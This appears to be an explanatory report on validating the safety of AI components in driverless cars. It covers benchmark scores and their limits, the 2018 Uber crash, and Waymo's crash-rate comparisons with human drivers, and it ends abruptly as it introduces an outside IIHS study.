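# Safety validation of AI in autonomous systems: benchmark scores, deployment evidence and defensible claims

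## What has to be shown before an autonomous system is released

An autonomous system is a machine that, once started, operates independently of human control. One example is the Docklands Light Railway in London, which has a good safety record in surroundings that its operators largely control: barriers keep people off the tracks and signals keep the trains apart. A driverless car, by contrast, shares the street with pedestrians, and weather, roadworks and other drivers change the situation from second to second. In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) add a second difference, that nobody has written down the car's objective in full. A person who sets out from York to London fills in the missing details on the way, whereas in a driverless car software has to do this.

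Before an autonomous car goes on the road with no one at the wheel, its developer has to show that it is safe enough. People disagree about what evidence would show this, partly because they confuse different kinds of claims.

### The parts of a driverless car

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), an automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together can perform the entire driving task, on a sustained basis, in a specific set of operating conditions. Engineers commonly describe it as a chain:

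- **Perception** turns the signals from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a list of objects and their positions.
- **Prediction** estimates where those objects will be over the next few seconds.
- **Planning** selects a path and a speed.
- **Control** converts the plan into steering, acceleration and braking.

The chain then starts again, because the car's movement has changed the scene. McDermid and colleagues divide the chain slightly differently (sense, understand, decide, act), and prediction would fall under understanding.

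An AI component is a part of the system whose behaviour comes from training data. Developers most often train the perception part, because nobody can write rules that pick out every pedestrian from an array of pixels. Planning may also contain trained parts. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024), the report of a seminar of safety engineers and machine-learning specialists, states that both sensing and decision making usually rely on machine learning. Control of the brakes and steering is more often conventional code.

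A pedestrian detector is about the simplest AI component that can kill someone. It takes in a camera image and returns boxes, each with a confidence that the box contains a person. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, built one and published every requirement and test. Their system, SMIRK, brakes a simulated car on a country road, and it works as follows:

1. A radar tracks objects ahead of the car.
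2. Ordinary code computes the time to collision, in essence the remaining distance divided by the closing speed.
3. If that time is under four seconds, the trained detector examines the camera image where the radar found the object.
4. A further check rejects an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike the images used in training.
5. If the object still counts as a pedestrian, the braking module applies full braking.

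Only the third and fourth steps involve machine learning. SMIRK is a complete example of what a developer has to document for one detector. It is not evidence about driverless cars, because it assists a human driver and its developers warn against ever using it in a real vehicle. Most of the documentation would still apply if the same detector were used in a driverless car, with one large exception.

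### Hazards, risk and operating conditions

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as moving towards a pedestrian whom the detector has missed. Borg and colleagues identified two hazards for SMIRK. In the "missed pedestrian" hazard, the car fails to brake. They rated the severity very high but noted that the human driver can still brake. A car without a driver lacks this safeguard. In "ghost braking", the car brakes hard for a traffic cone or an animal, and the driver has no chance to intervene. Tuning the detector to miss fewer people will usually cause more ghost braking, so the developer cannot simply make it more cautious.

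Risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, treats a system as safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates. Under this definition, even a safe system carries some risk, and somebody has to decide how much is tolerable. Commercial jet flight, for example, had a fatality risk of 0.11 per million flights in 2022. At that rate, a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident. For driverless vehicles, the European Commission's 2022 regulation calls a risk unreasonable when it exceeds that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations, though other authorities could set a different limit.

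Any such judgement applies only to stated conditions. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, weather, speeds, hours and other conditions in which the developer intends the system to work. SMIRK's ODD covers only single-lane asphalt roads through open fields, in clear daylight with the sun overhead, with no other traffic, at most one pedestrian and a top speed of 70 km/h. A city robotaxi needs a far larger one. The developer must write the ODD down, and the car must continuously compare actual conditions with it while driving. *VeriODD* (2025) sets out to automate that comparison.

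Verification checks that a system meets its stated requirements, while validation checks that a system which meets them is safe in real use. SMIRK shows why a developer needs both. Its requirements cover only upright pedestrians, and its developers say they did not design it for people sitting or lying on the road. A detector could therefore pass every verification test and still miss someone who has fallen. Engineers look for such omissions during validation, but they can never be certain they have found them all.

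In that example, the car hits a person even though the camera works and the code runs as written. Older safety standards for cars dealt mainly with malfunctions, such as a failed sensor or a software bug. European law now distinguishes the two kinds of hazard. The 2022 regulation uses "functional safety" for hazards that arise from malfunctions and "operational safety" for hazards that occur without a fault, and its examples of the second kind include missed detections, fog and low sun. The standard ISO 21448, known as SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality), covers much the same hazards as operational safety, and these account for most of the difficulty with AI components.

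### Why learned components strain ordinary safety engineering

In ordinary safety engineering, engineers start from the hazards and derive requirements for the whole system. They then split these into requirements for each part, build the parts, and test the parts and then the assembled system against the requirements. This method depends on written requirements, faults that someone can find and repair, and a way to tell when testing has covered enough, and an AI component weakens all three.

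Analysts derive the safety requirements for a detector from what the vehicle must do. *The missing link* (2021), a paper on safety cases for perception, gives the example of a car that must stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. From this, analysts derive a requirement that the detector place each pedestrian within 50 centimetres of the true position. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, give a more detailed requirement: the box that the detector draws may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole person. A test can settle whether the detector meets these requirements on a given image, but the definition of a pedestrian comes from the training images and their labels. Even the 50 centimetre requirement depends on a labelling rule, because somebody has to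 decide which edge of the body counts as the position.

Hawkins and colleagues describe requirements of this kind as "implicitly encoded in the data". They acknowledge that this spares developers from writing requirements nobody can specify, but they point out that the data may contain no examples of rare events such as accidents. If no training image shows a person half hidden behind a large parcel, no written requirement will reveal the gap.

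Trained models are also harder to repair than conventional software. When conventional braking software fails, an engineer can reproduce the failure, find the faulty line, correct it and explain why the correction works. A neural network, the usual form of a detector, consists of millions or billions of numerical parameters that training adjusts together. If it ignores people behind parcels, there is no faulty line to correct. The National Academies conclude that engineers cannot inspect such a model to find its errors or the gaps in its coverage. Troubitsyna and colleagues argue that engineers know what to test in hardware because it obeys physical laws, and in ordinary software because it obeys logical ones, but that no comparable theory exists for trained models. They infer that, for now, such models should be used only in functions whose failure people can accept. This cautious rule is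 hard to reconcile with their own observation that driverless cars already rely on machine learning to sense the road.

Testers must also decide when to stop testing. For a conventional function with a handful of inputs, they can list the ranges and boundary values. But a camera image has so many pixels that, as the National Academies observe, every image lies far from every other, and it is unclear what "covering" the possible inputs would mean. The ODD is of limited help because "clear daytime weather" specifies a set of days, not the images a camera could record on them. Existing methods also have trouble determining whether a new image resembles the training data, which limits how far a check like SMIRK's fourth step can be trusted.

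The National Academies illustrate the gap between benchmark performance and safety requirements with two figures. An error rate of 5% is considered excellent on ImageNet, a well-known benchmark (a shared test set with a fixed scoring rule) for labelling photographs, while standards for critical subsystems require failure rates below one in a billion. The comparison is rough, because one rate measures wrong labels per photograph and the other measures subsystem failures, and a car that misses a pedestrian in one frame gets another frame a fraction of a second later. It therefore doesn't prove that a car with an imperfect detector is unsafe. But the gap is large enough that better training alone is very unlikely to close it, so the National Academies want designers to build systems that allow for uncertain perception.

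### A score, a component and a system in use

The table gives three statements about the pedestrian detector. The figures in the first two follow SMIRK's requirements, but the wording is illustrative.

| Subject | Statement | What someone has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| A score | The detector finds 93% of the labelled pedestrians in a fixed set of test images. | The count on those images |
| A component | Throughout the ODD, in 99% of sequences of five frames, the detector misses no pedestrian within 80 metres in more than one frame. | That the tests represent the ODD and leave out no kind of pedestrian found there |
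| A system in use | In service within its ODD, the car harms pedestrians no more than the tolerable level of risk allows. | How the whole car behaves among real people over time |

The score can be true while the statement about the component is false, even if the test images are perfectly representative. Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian in 7% of frames. If misses were independent, about 4% of five-frame sequences would contain two or more, four times what the component statement permits. But real misses tend to cluster, because consecutive frames look alike. At the extreme, the same 7% could come from seven pedestrians in every hundred whom the detector never finds. A score of 93% is compatible with either pattern, although the two pose very different risks to pedestrians.

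Scores also weigh all errors equally unless someone assigns them different weights. Hawkins and colleagues point out that misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph matters less than misreading it as 70 mph, yet each counts as one misclassification. For this reason, they say that risk generally cannot be measured directly from a model.

As well as testing each component, developers have to show that the whole system is safe in use. At 70 km/h a car covers about 78 metres in four seconds, so a detector with a range of 80 metres leaves about four seconds to respond. Whether that is enough depends on the planning software, the brakes, the road surface and the vehicle behind. A second sensor can compensate for a mediocre detector, and Hawkins and colleagues accept that engineers may ask less of an AI component where conventional parts provide such redundancy.

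Troubitsyna and colleagues call a "safety metric" for machine learning a contradiction in terms, because safety is a property of the system. This is probably too strict as a rule for daily work. Engineers have to set targets for the detector somehow, and participants in the same seminar asked for better ways to derive such targets from the needs of the whole vehicle. But a target is meaningful only if it is derived that way. Otherwise, 93% only describes how the detector performed on a set of images.

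The main positions on release differ over how to get from the first row of the table to the last. Some people would base the decision on how the crash records of driverless fleets compare with those of human drivers. Others argue that constructed tests and simulation can replace many miles of road driving, since they can stage dangerous situations that a fleet seldom meets. Many safety engineers want developers to combine all the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Still others rely mainly on design and runtime limits to keep the car safe when its AI component is wrong.

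These camps disagree about whether a fleet that does less harm on average may go on failing in the same way in the same situation, how much of the evidence still holds after a software update or a move to another city, and who should check that evidence. The last question has become more pressing since June 2026. That month, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving, including a shared method of validation, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

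## What benchmark scores show and where they stop

The best reason to use a benchmark is that its results are repeatable. The images and the scoring rule stay fixed, so if the score changes, the system must have changed. Suppose an engineer retrains a pedestrian detector to cope better with rain, and its score on night-time images falls from 93% to 88%. The engineer learns by the next morning, without putting a car on the road, that the retraining made night-time detection worse. A road test could hardly show this as clearly, because traffic and weather differ from one drive to the next.

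Benchmark tests on recorded data are also orders of magnitude faster than simulated drives and almost perfectly repeatable, according to *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). A set of drives in CARLA, a widely used simulator of urban traffic, takes hours for each model, and the same model's score can differ by about five points out of 100 between runs.

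Testing every system on the same benchmark can reveal weaknesses that a developer might not have looked for. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven planners on one set of difficult scenes. PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, scored highest overall but gave an uncomfortable ride, which earlier benchmarks had not revealed. Cao and colleagues also warn that even a newer version of a standard numerical library can shift the scores, so such comparisons hold only if everyone runs the same code.

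An engineer can use a benchmark to detect whether an update has made a system worse without any theory of how the score relates to safety. Broader claims need such a theory, and the first difficulty in supporting them is the test data.

### The test set and the conditions it stands for

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al.), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalised accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of test items, while generalised accuracy is performance on all potential items similar to those in the set.

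A detector that finds 930 of the 1,000 labelled pedestrians in a test set, and always gives the same output for the same image, has a benchmark accuracy of exactly 93%. That score is only an estimate of its accuracy in the larger population the pedestrians came from. If they are an independent random sample of that population, the 95% confidence interval extends about 1.6 percentage points either side of 93%. Driving data seldom meets that condition. If the pedestrians came from 50 short drives, 20 from each, and in the extreme case the detector found either everyone in a drive or no one, the test set would carry only as much information as 50 independent cases, and the margin would grow to about seven points.

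According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of this work, two systems can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. NIST's examples are 22 language models answering questions, but the same holds for detectors. A leaderboard can correctly rank one detector above another on its own images without showing which would score higher on new images collected in the same way.

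Even generalised accuracy applies only to inputs similar to those in the test set. If a developer collects every image in dry weather and the ODD includes rain, more images of the same kind will shrink the confidence interval but won't measure performance in rain. Applying a score to different conditions can produce large errors. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained networks to steer a car through a simulated town in CARLA, then tested them in that town and in a second town with weather that was not in the training data. Two of the networks each completed 92% of their trips in the first town, but in the second town one completed 8% and the other 56%.

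The town and the weather changed together, so the experiment does not show which one made the networks perform worse. The networks learned from at most 80 hours of driving, and a current system's performance might well drop less. But the two networks' identical scores in the first town did not indicate that one would perform much better than the other in the second.

### What the scoring rule counts

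Most recorded driving is uneventful, so an average over frames mostly reflects how a model handles uneventful driving. Codevilla and colleagues also tested three models on real dashboard video, where each had to choose between accelerating, braking, turning left and turning right. Average accuracy ranged from 78% to 83%. In turns it ranged from 32% to 51%, and the gap between the best and worst models was more than three times as wide.

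A detection rate has the same defect, with more dangerous consequences, because it counts every missed object equally. Two detectors could each find 930 of 1,000 labelled objects and score 93%. The first might miss 70 parked cars more than 100 metres away, while the second misses 60 of those cars and ten children in the road within 20 metres.

One remedy is to weight each error by the harm it could do. A developer could count only objects the car would reach within a few seconds, or penalise a missed pedestrian more than a missed car. The right weights depend on how the vehicle drives, since missing an object 60 metres away matters at 70 km/h but hardly at all at walking pace.

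Benchmarks for planning already do something of this kind. NAVSIM, which tests planners on recorded real traffic, scores a four-second plan as follows:

Score = NC × DAC × (5 × TTC + 2 × C + 5 × EP) / 12

NC stands for "no at-fault collision" and DAC for "drivable area compliance". A plan that scores zero on either gets zero overall. The bracket averages three other measures: time to collision (TTC), comfort (C) and progress along the route (EP).

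Bench2Drive tests driving models on 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator. Its Driving Score for a route is the percentage completed, multiplied by 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle and 0.70 for running a red light. A car that hits a pedestrian and finishes the route therefore scores 50, the same as a car that stops halfway and harms nobody. Under an older version of the rules, each instance of driving too slowly also multiplies the score by 0.70, so two instances lower the score slightly more than hitting a pedestrian does (a multiplier of 0.49 against 0.50). These weights may be sensible for ranking research models, which have to complete some of a route before they can be compared, but they would not be acceptable as a statement of tolerable risk.

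It is also hard to guess which ways of weighting errors will track driving quality. Codevilla and colleagues expected steering errors to matter more at higher speeds, but weighting errors by speed did not make them agree better with how well the car drove. Cao and colleagues found that a perception score and the quality of the resulting plans did not change together. They gave one planner real images, then computer-generated versions of the same views. The perception score, which measures how well the planner's map of roads, walkways and vehicles overlaps the true one, fell from 46.0 to 37.6, while the planning score fell only from 62.3 to 61.0. When they shifted the generated views to positions off the human driver's path, the perception score barely changed, at 36.9, but the planning score dropped to 44.2. The shifted views also present harder situations, and the test used only one planner,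 so the figures don't prove that perception scores are useless. However, a developer cannot assume that a given change in the perception score will always bring the same change in the planning score.

### Scores that ignore consequences

An open-loop test scores a system's output against recorded data. Typically, a human has driven the route, the system proposes a path for the next few seconds, and the score is the average distance between that path and the human's. The proposed path does not affect the next image, which always shows the road from where the human was. In a closed-loop test, the system's output moves the car, so each mistake changes the system's next input.

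Suppose a planner drifts five centimetres to the left every second. A four-second plan ends 20 centimetres from the human driver's path, which is an excellent score. In a closed-loop test, the car is three metres off after a minute if nothing corrects the drift, which puts it in the next lane.

Codevilla and colleagues calculated the errors of 45 steering models on recorded drives, then had each model attempt 25 trips. Among the more accurate half of the models, the correlation between lower error and more completed trips in the unfamiliar town was only 0.39. Of two models with similar errors, one completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every one, usually because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. Such a mistake lasts a second or two and hardly affects the model's average error. Adding images from side-facing cameras to the test data raised the correlation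 to 0.77, because those images resemble what a car sees once it has strayed off course.

As Wang and colleagues report, Daniel Dauner and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2023 using nuPlan, a planning benchmark built on recorded traffic. They found that a planner's distance from the human driver's path did not meaningfully correlate with its closed-loop driving performance, and that the top open-loop entry in that year's nuPlan competition did poorly once it controlled the car.

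Researchers then developed the NAVSIM score, which changed the open-loop test to measure whether a plan would cause a collision or leave the road instead of how closely it copies the human. *NAVSIM* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, reports that this score agreed with closed-loop results better than nuPlan's own open-loop score did. The agreement was closer when the closed-loop drives lasted four seconds than when they lasted 15, as one would expect if consequences take time to build up. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, classes the first version of NAVSIM as open-loop even though it rolls each plan forward in a simple simulation, because the planner plans once and receives no feedback.

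Cao and colleagues built the second version to supply some of that feedback at low cost. It works in four steps:

1. The planner proposes a four-second path from a real image, and the path receives a score.
2. The planner then plans again from about a dozen images, generated beforehand, that show the scene from positions where a car might have ended up.
3. These second plans also receive scores, and those that start near the end of the first path count most.
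4. The two stages' scores are multiplied together.

This method takes about 13 planning runs per scene, rather than the 80 needed for an eight-second closed-loop simulation. Cao and colleagues tested it on 83 planners, 37 rule-based and 46 trained, and compared the results with those from closed-loop drives in nuPlan. Wang and colleagues instead collected published scores for systems that other researchers had entered in both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive.

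| Study | Systems | Open-loop measure | Strength of correlation with closed-loop result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codevilla and colleagues | Better half of 45 models | Steering error, front camera | 0.39 |
| Codevilla and colleagues | Better half of 45 models | Steering error, three cameras | 0.77 |
| Cao and colleagues | 83 planners | Safety-based score, one stage | 0.83 |
| Cao and colleagues | 83 planners | Safety-based score, two stages | 0.89 |
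| Wang and colleagues | 7 systems | Distance from the human's path | 0.36 |
| Wang and colleagues | 8 systems | NAVSIM score | 0.90 |

The figures are not strictly comparable, since Wang and colleagues correlate ranks and the other two studies correlate the scores themselves. The 0.36 is also doubtful, because the same method gives about 0.14 on the seven pairs of numbers that Wang and colleagues print. With so few systems, neither value can be statistically distinguished from zero. The 0.90 comes from eight systems that differ in sensors, network design and training data, and most of the closed-loop scores come from single runs.

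Still, across quite different designs, how closely a system copies a human driver predicts little, while a score built around collisions and road boundaries predicts a good deal. The outcome it predicts, however, is only another benchmark score, Bench2Drive's Driving Score. Among the parts of the NAVSIM score, progress correlated most strongly with the Driving Score (0.83) and collision avoidance least strongly (0.45). One reason is that all eight systems scored near the top of the collision scale, so it barely distinguished them. Another is that the Driving Score depends heavily on finishing the route.

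SafeDrive, for example, had the best figures of the eight systems for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and keeping a safe distance in time, yet it ranked only fifth by Driving Score on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this ranking to penalties for slow driving. That explanation is hard to reconcile with their own description of the scoring rules, under which slow driving is reported separately.

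Cao and colleagues state that they claim no correlation with real-vehicle performance. Such a claim would also require evidence that the simulator resembles the road, which is a separate question.

### Tuning to the leaderboard

Choosing the detector with the best test score inflates the reported score, even when everyone is honest. Suppose 100 detectors would each find 93% of pedestrians in the long run, and a developer tests them all on the same 1,000 pedestrians. If their errors are unrelated, the best will score about 95% by luck, but it will find about 93% on new images. Real detectors tend to miss the same pedestrians, so the effect is usually smaller, but it grows with every round of testing on the same set.

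Repeated selection also favours whatever the scoring rule rewards. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Zhiqi Li and colleagues on nuScenes, a popular set of recorded drives. A simple network matched the best open-loop scores of the time using only the car's own speed and acceleration, with no data about the road. In most recorded scenes the car carries on as before, so a path that continues its current motion is close to the one the human driver took.

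Closed-loop benchmarks have similar loopholes. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found that Bench2Drive's standard controller can override the model's steering and steer towards the next point on the route instead. In some scenarios this happened in more than half of all frames. They switched this override off and reran two of the field's most cited driving models, UniAD and VAD, on ten routes. VAD's Driving Score hardly changed (52.37 before, 52.49 after), but UniAD's fell from 53.42 to 19.76, and it no longer completed any route successfully.

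The control was a program that ignores its sensors, drives at a constant five metres per second and steers towards the next route point. It scored 48.57, within five points of both models under the standard rules. Repeated runs of one model can differ by about five points, so the benchmark could barely distinguish either model from the control on those routes. The fault affects only models that use the standard controller, two of the eight that Aghajanzadeh and colleagues examined. It doesn't affect the much higher scores of newer systems such as SparseDriveV2, which reaches 87 on the full set of routes.

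Bench2Drive's comfort score had a fault that affected all eight models. The benchmark divides each drive into one-second pieces and calculates the share in which acceleration, jerk and turning stay within limits. A stationary car always passes, while errors in the code, including a confusion of degrees with radians, caused most pieces with actual driving to fail. Across the eight models, the comfort score had a correlation of 0.97 with the time spent standing still. The two models with the lowest Driving Scores, UniAD and VAD, had the highest comfort scores, and each stood still for almost half the time. When Aghajanzadeh and colleagues corrected the code and scored comfort per stretch of road, the correlation fell to 0.06.

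Such a fault can do harm even if nobody exploits it deliberately. A team that used this comfort score to choose between versions of its model would gradually have selected for cars that get stuck.

### Errors that last

Missed frames tend to cluster, and the degree of clustering can matter far more than the number of misses. Suppose a detector misses 0.1% of frames in which a pedestrian is ahead, and that harm requires five misses in a row because the tracking software can bridge shorter gaps.

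If misses are independent, the probability that five given consecutive frames are all misses is 0.001⁵, or 10⁻¹⁵. If each miss is instead followed by another with probability 0.9, the probability is 0.001 × 0.9⁴, or about 6.6 in 10,000, which is more than 600 billion times higher. The score is 99.9% of frames in both cases, because runs of misses start less often in the second case but last longer, ten frames on average.

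At ten frames a second, the detector with independent misses would miss a pedestrian five times in a row about once in three million years of watching, while the other would do so between two and three times an hour. To tell the two apart, a developer has to keep the frames in order and report how long misses last, or how many pedestrians the detector loses for half a second or more.

NIST's statistical model similarly separates variation between test items from variation across repeated attempts at the same item. The language models averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on questions of logical validity. On the table problems, results varied less across attempts at the same question but more between questions, so the failures were concentrated in particular questions. The equivalent for a detector is missing the same pedestrian in frame after frame.

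Measuring how long errors last may not be enough either. Codevilla and colleagues argued that a steady steering bias in one direction must end in a crash, and built a measure that adds up steering errors over time. To their surprise, it predicted driving success no better. The model that crashed did so because of short errors in turns, so where an error occurs can matter as much as how long it lasts.

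### A pedestrian detected in time

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel while the automated driving system (ADS) drove. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the final seconds from the car's data.

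| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not on the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, not on the path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, not on the path |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, not on the path |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
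| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly on the path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | On the path |

The sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system tracked her until the crash. Whenever the system changed its label for her, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not determine that she was walking steadily across the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary. When it kept a label long enough to predict movement, it predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would continue along its lane.

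When the system detected the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared false alarms, and relied on the operator to step in. By then the system could no longer avoid the collision. It was not designed to brake hard just to make a collision less severe, and the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

The car had room to stop. It was about 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before impact, and it needed a little over 40 metres to stop from 45 mph within the system's own limits on how hard and how abruptly it could brake.

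In this encounter, the system would have scored almost perfectly on a benchmark that counts any object detected in the right place, but it would have failed in every frame on one that requires the label "pedestrian", which it never applied. A developer using the stricter rule would have seen the labelling problem, but neither rule tests what the software does when a label changes or whether the car brakes.

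Any such test would also leave out the people and the organisation involved. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking without fully replacing it.

### Claims that a benchmark result can support

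After the crash, Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started controlled braking more than four seconds before impact, as Fortune (2019) reported. This is the company's own claim, but a benchmark can support claims of this kind, in which new software passes on a fixed input that the old version failed. Anyone with the data and the software could check it. Passing would not show that the revised car can handle the next person who crosses in an unexpected place.

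Benchmark comparisons are more reliable between versions of one system than between different systems. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 study from the driverless taxi operator Waymo, in which open-loop error and closed-loop failures fell together in a regular way as the researchers added data and computing power. The relation held within one family of models but not across different designs. An engineer can therefore give some weight to a better open-loop score for the next version of the same planner, but much less to a rival's leaderboard position.

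A benchmark can also support a claim about how a component performs throughout its ODD, but the requirements are stricter. The developer has to draw the test cases at random from the ODD, keep them out of training and tuning, and count encounters with separate pedestrians instead of frames. To claim with 95% confidence that the detector succeeds in at least 99% of encounters, the developer needs about 300 independent encounters without a failure. To claim a failure rate below one in a million at the same confidence, the developer needs about three million without a failure, all correctly labeled.

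Current planning scores are far from that range. The eight systems that Wang and colleagues compared score between 97.8 and 99.5 on avoiding at-fault collisions in NAVSIM's four-second scenes. These scores aren't crash rates, since a real car revises its plan many times in four seconds and the vehicles around it react. If they were, even 99.5 would mean a collision about every 13 minutes. Going from 98 to 99.5 is a real improvement on the test, but nobody can convert it into injuries avoided per million miles.

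Refuting a claim takes far less data than supporting one. If the detector repeatedly fails to detect a clearly visible child in one sequence within the ODD, that sequence disproves a claim that it never does so, and the developer has to find out why before release. A poor result is conclusive only if the labels are right and the test software works as intended, as the repairs to Bench2Drive show.

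## The view that the record on the road should decide

Traffic-safety researchers start with injuries on the road rather than a benchmark score. They divide the number of crashes a driverless fleet has had by the miles it has driven, then compare that rate with the human baseline, the crash rate of human drivers in the same places. Researchers judged electronic stability control and automatic emergency braking in much the same way.

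This method is attractive because it measures the harm itself. The crash record also includes failures that no tester imagined, and it reflects how the whole car, including its brakes and maps, performs in real traffic. People can interpret the record without understanding the car's neural network.

Supporters also argue that delay can cause harm. Waymo cites a modelling study by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, that compared releasing driverless cars when they are only slightly safer than human drivers with waiting years for much safer ones. Early release prevented more harm in the model. But this result rests on the assumption that the cars are already slightly safer when released, which is what a developer has to show.

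### Matching the two sides

The calculation needs only crash counts and miles driven for the fleet and for human drivers. Most of the work goes into making the figures for the two groups comparable. Researchers from Waymo, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, and several other organisations have written a checklist of good practice for such studies, called RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation). Waymo designed its own comparison to comply with it.

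The fair measure for comparing a driverless fleet with human drivers is crashed vehicles per mile, because the fleet records only its own cars' miles and crashes. If two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then collide with each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, yet each driver crashed once in 100. Using the wrong unit causes a large error. In 2022, US vehicles travelled 3.2 trillion miles, and police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles. Per million miles, that is 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles.

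The checklist also recommends crashes per mile over miles per crash, which misleads people comparing improvements. Going from 250,000 to 500,000 miles per crash halves the crash rate. Going from 750,000 to a million adds the same 250,000 miles but cuts the rate by only a quarter.

A comparison between automated and human driving must also use the same definition of a crash for both. Companies have to report crashes of automated vehicles to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, under a rule called the Standing General Order. Until June 2025 the rule covered damage of any amount, so the reports include minor incidents that human drivers do not call the police about, such as a car scraping its underside while turning into a parking lot. In an early comparison over 7.1 million miles, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023) at Waymo called their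 result for property damage inconclusive because they could not construct a matching human baseline.

Waymo now focuses on three outcomes that both kinds of record capture better: crashes that injure anyone, crashes that deploy any airbag, and crashes that seriously injure or kill anyone. It counts these regardless of who was at fault or whether the injured person was in its car. Like police data, its counts exclude cases in which its car was parked or nothing touched it.

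The human drivers must also have driven on similar roads. Waymo takes crash and mileage data for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It then divides each region into areas of about half a square mile and weights them by how much its own cars drive there. Suppose human drivers have six crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and drive equally in both, so their average is four. A taxi fleet that drives three-quarters of its miles downtown should be compared with a baseline of five. According to release notes from Waymo (2025), this weighting raised the baseline by 18% for airbag crashes and 29% for injury crashes in data up to July 2024.

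Waymo also adjusts for injury crashes that human drivers never report. It uses NHTSA's estimate that 32% of injury crashes are missing from police records, so it raises the police count by about 47%. It doesn't adjust the counts of airbag crashes or serious-injury crashes this way.

### Waymo's figures to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The rates in the table are Waymo's, measured in crashed vehicles per million miles. The counts are calculated from its published percentages.

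| Outcome | Waymo's rate | Human baseline | Crashes expected at the baseline | Waymo's crashes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |

The most striking claim rests on a count of three serious crashes. Waymo gives the reduction as 94.82%, or 55 crashes, which implies 58 expected crashes (55 ÷ 0.9482) and leaves three. The figures for individual cities also imply three, with one in Phoenix, two in San Francisco and none elsewhere.

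With a count this small, chance could easily have produced one crash or six instead of three. Waymo accounts for this with an exact Poisson interval, based on the distribution that gives the probability of each possible count of rare, independent events around a known average. The upper end, 8.77, is the average at which three or fewer crashes would have only a 2.5% chance of occurring. The lower end, 0.62, is the average at which three or more would have a 2.5% chance. Dividing both by 58 puts Waymo's rate of serious crashes between 85% and 99% below the baseline. Chance hardly affects the baseline itself, because human drivers cover billions of miles.

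The interval does not account for errors in the crash counts. Waymo relies on a police report to classify an injury as serious, and if it cannot obtain one before publication, it marks the crash "unknown". If three such crashes later proved serious, the reduction would be 90%, with an interval from 77% to 96%. The baseline might also be wrong. If it were double the true figure, the expected number of crashes would be 29, and Waymo's three would still be a 90% reduction, or about 70% at the lower end of the interval.

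The injury figure depends more on the adjustments, both of which favour Waymo. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the expected number falls from 1,024 to about 700 and the reduction from 82% to 74%. Removing the weighting by location as well, assuming its effect is the same size as in 2024, lowers the reduction to about 66%. The adjustments therefore account for only part of the reduction.

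Uncertainty and adjustments in the crash estimates matter more when someone converts percentage reductions into a number of people. Waymo (2026) has stated that "at least 841 people" avoided injuries. It may say "at least" because every injury crash hurts at least one person, but 841 is a central estimate of the crashes avoided, so the true number could be lower. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the estimate would be about 510.

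### A count by outside researchers

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the IIHS, made a separate comparison. They proceeded as follows:

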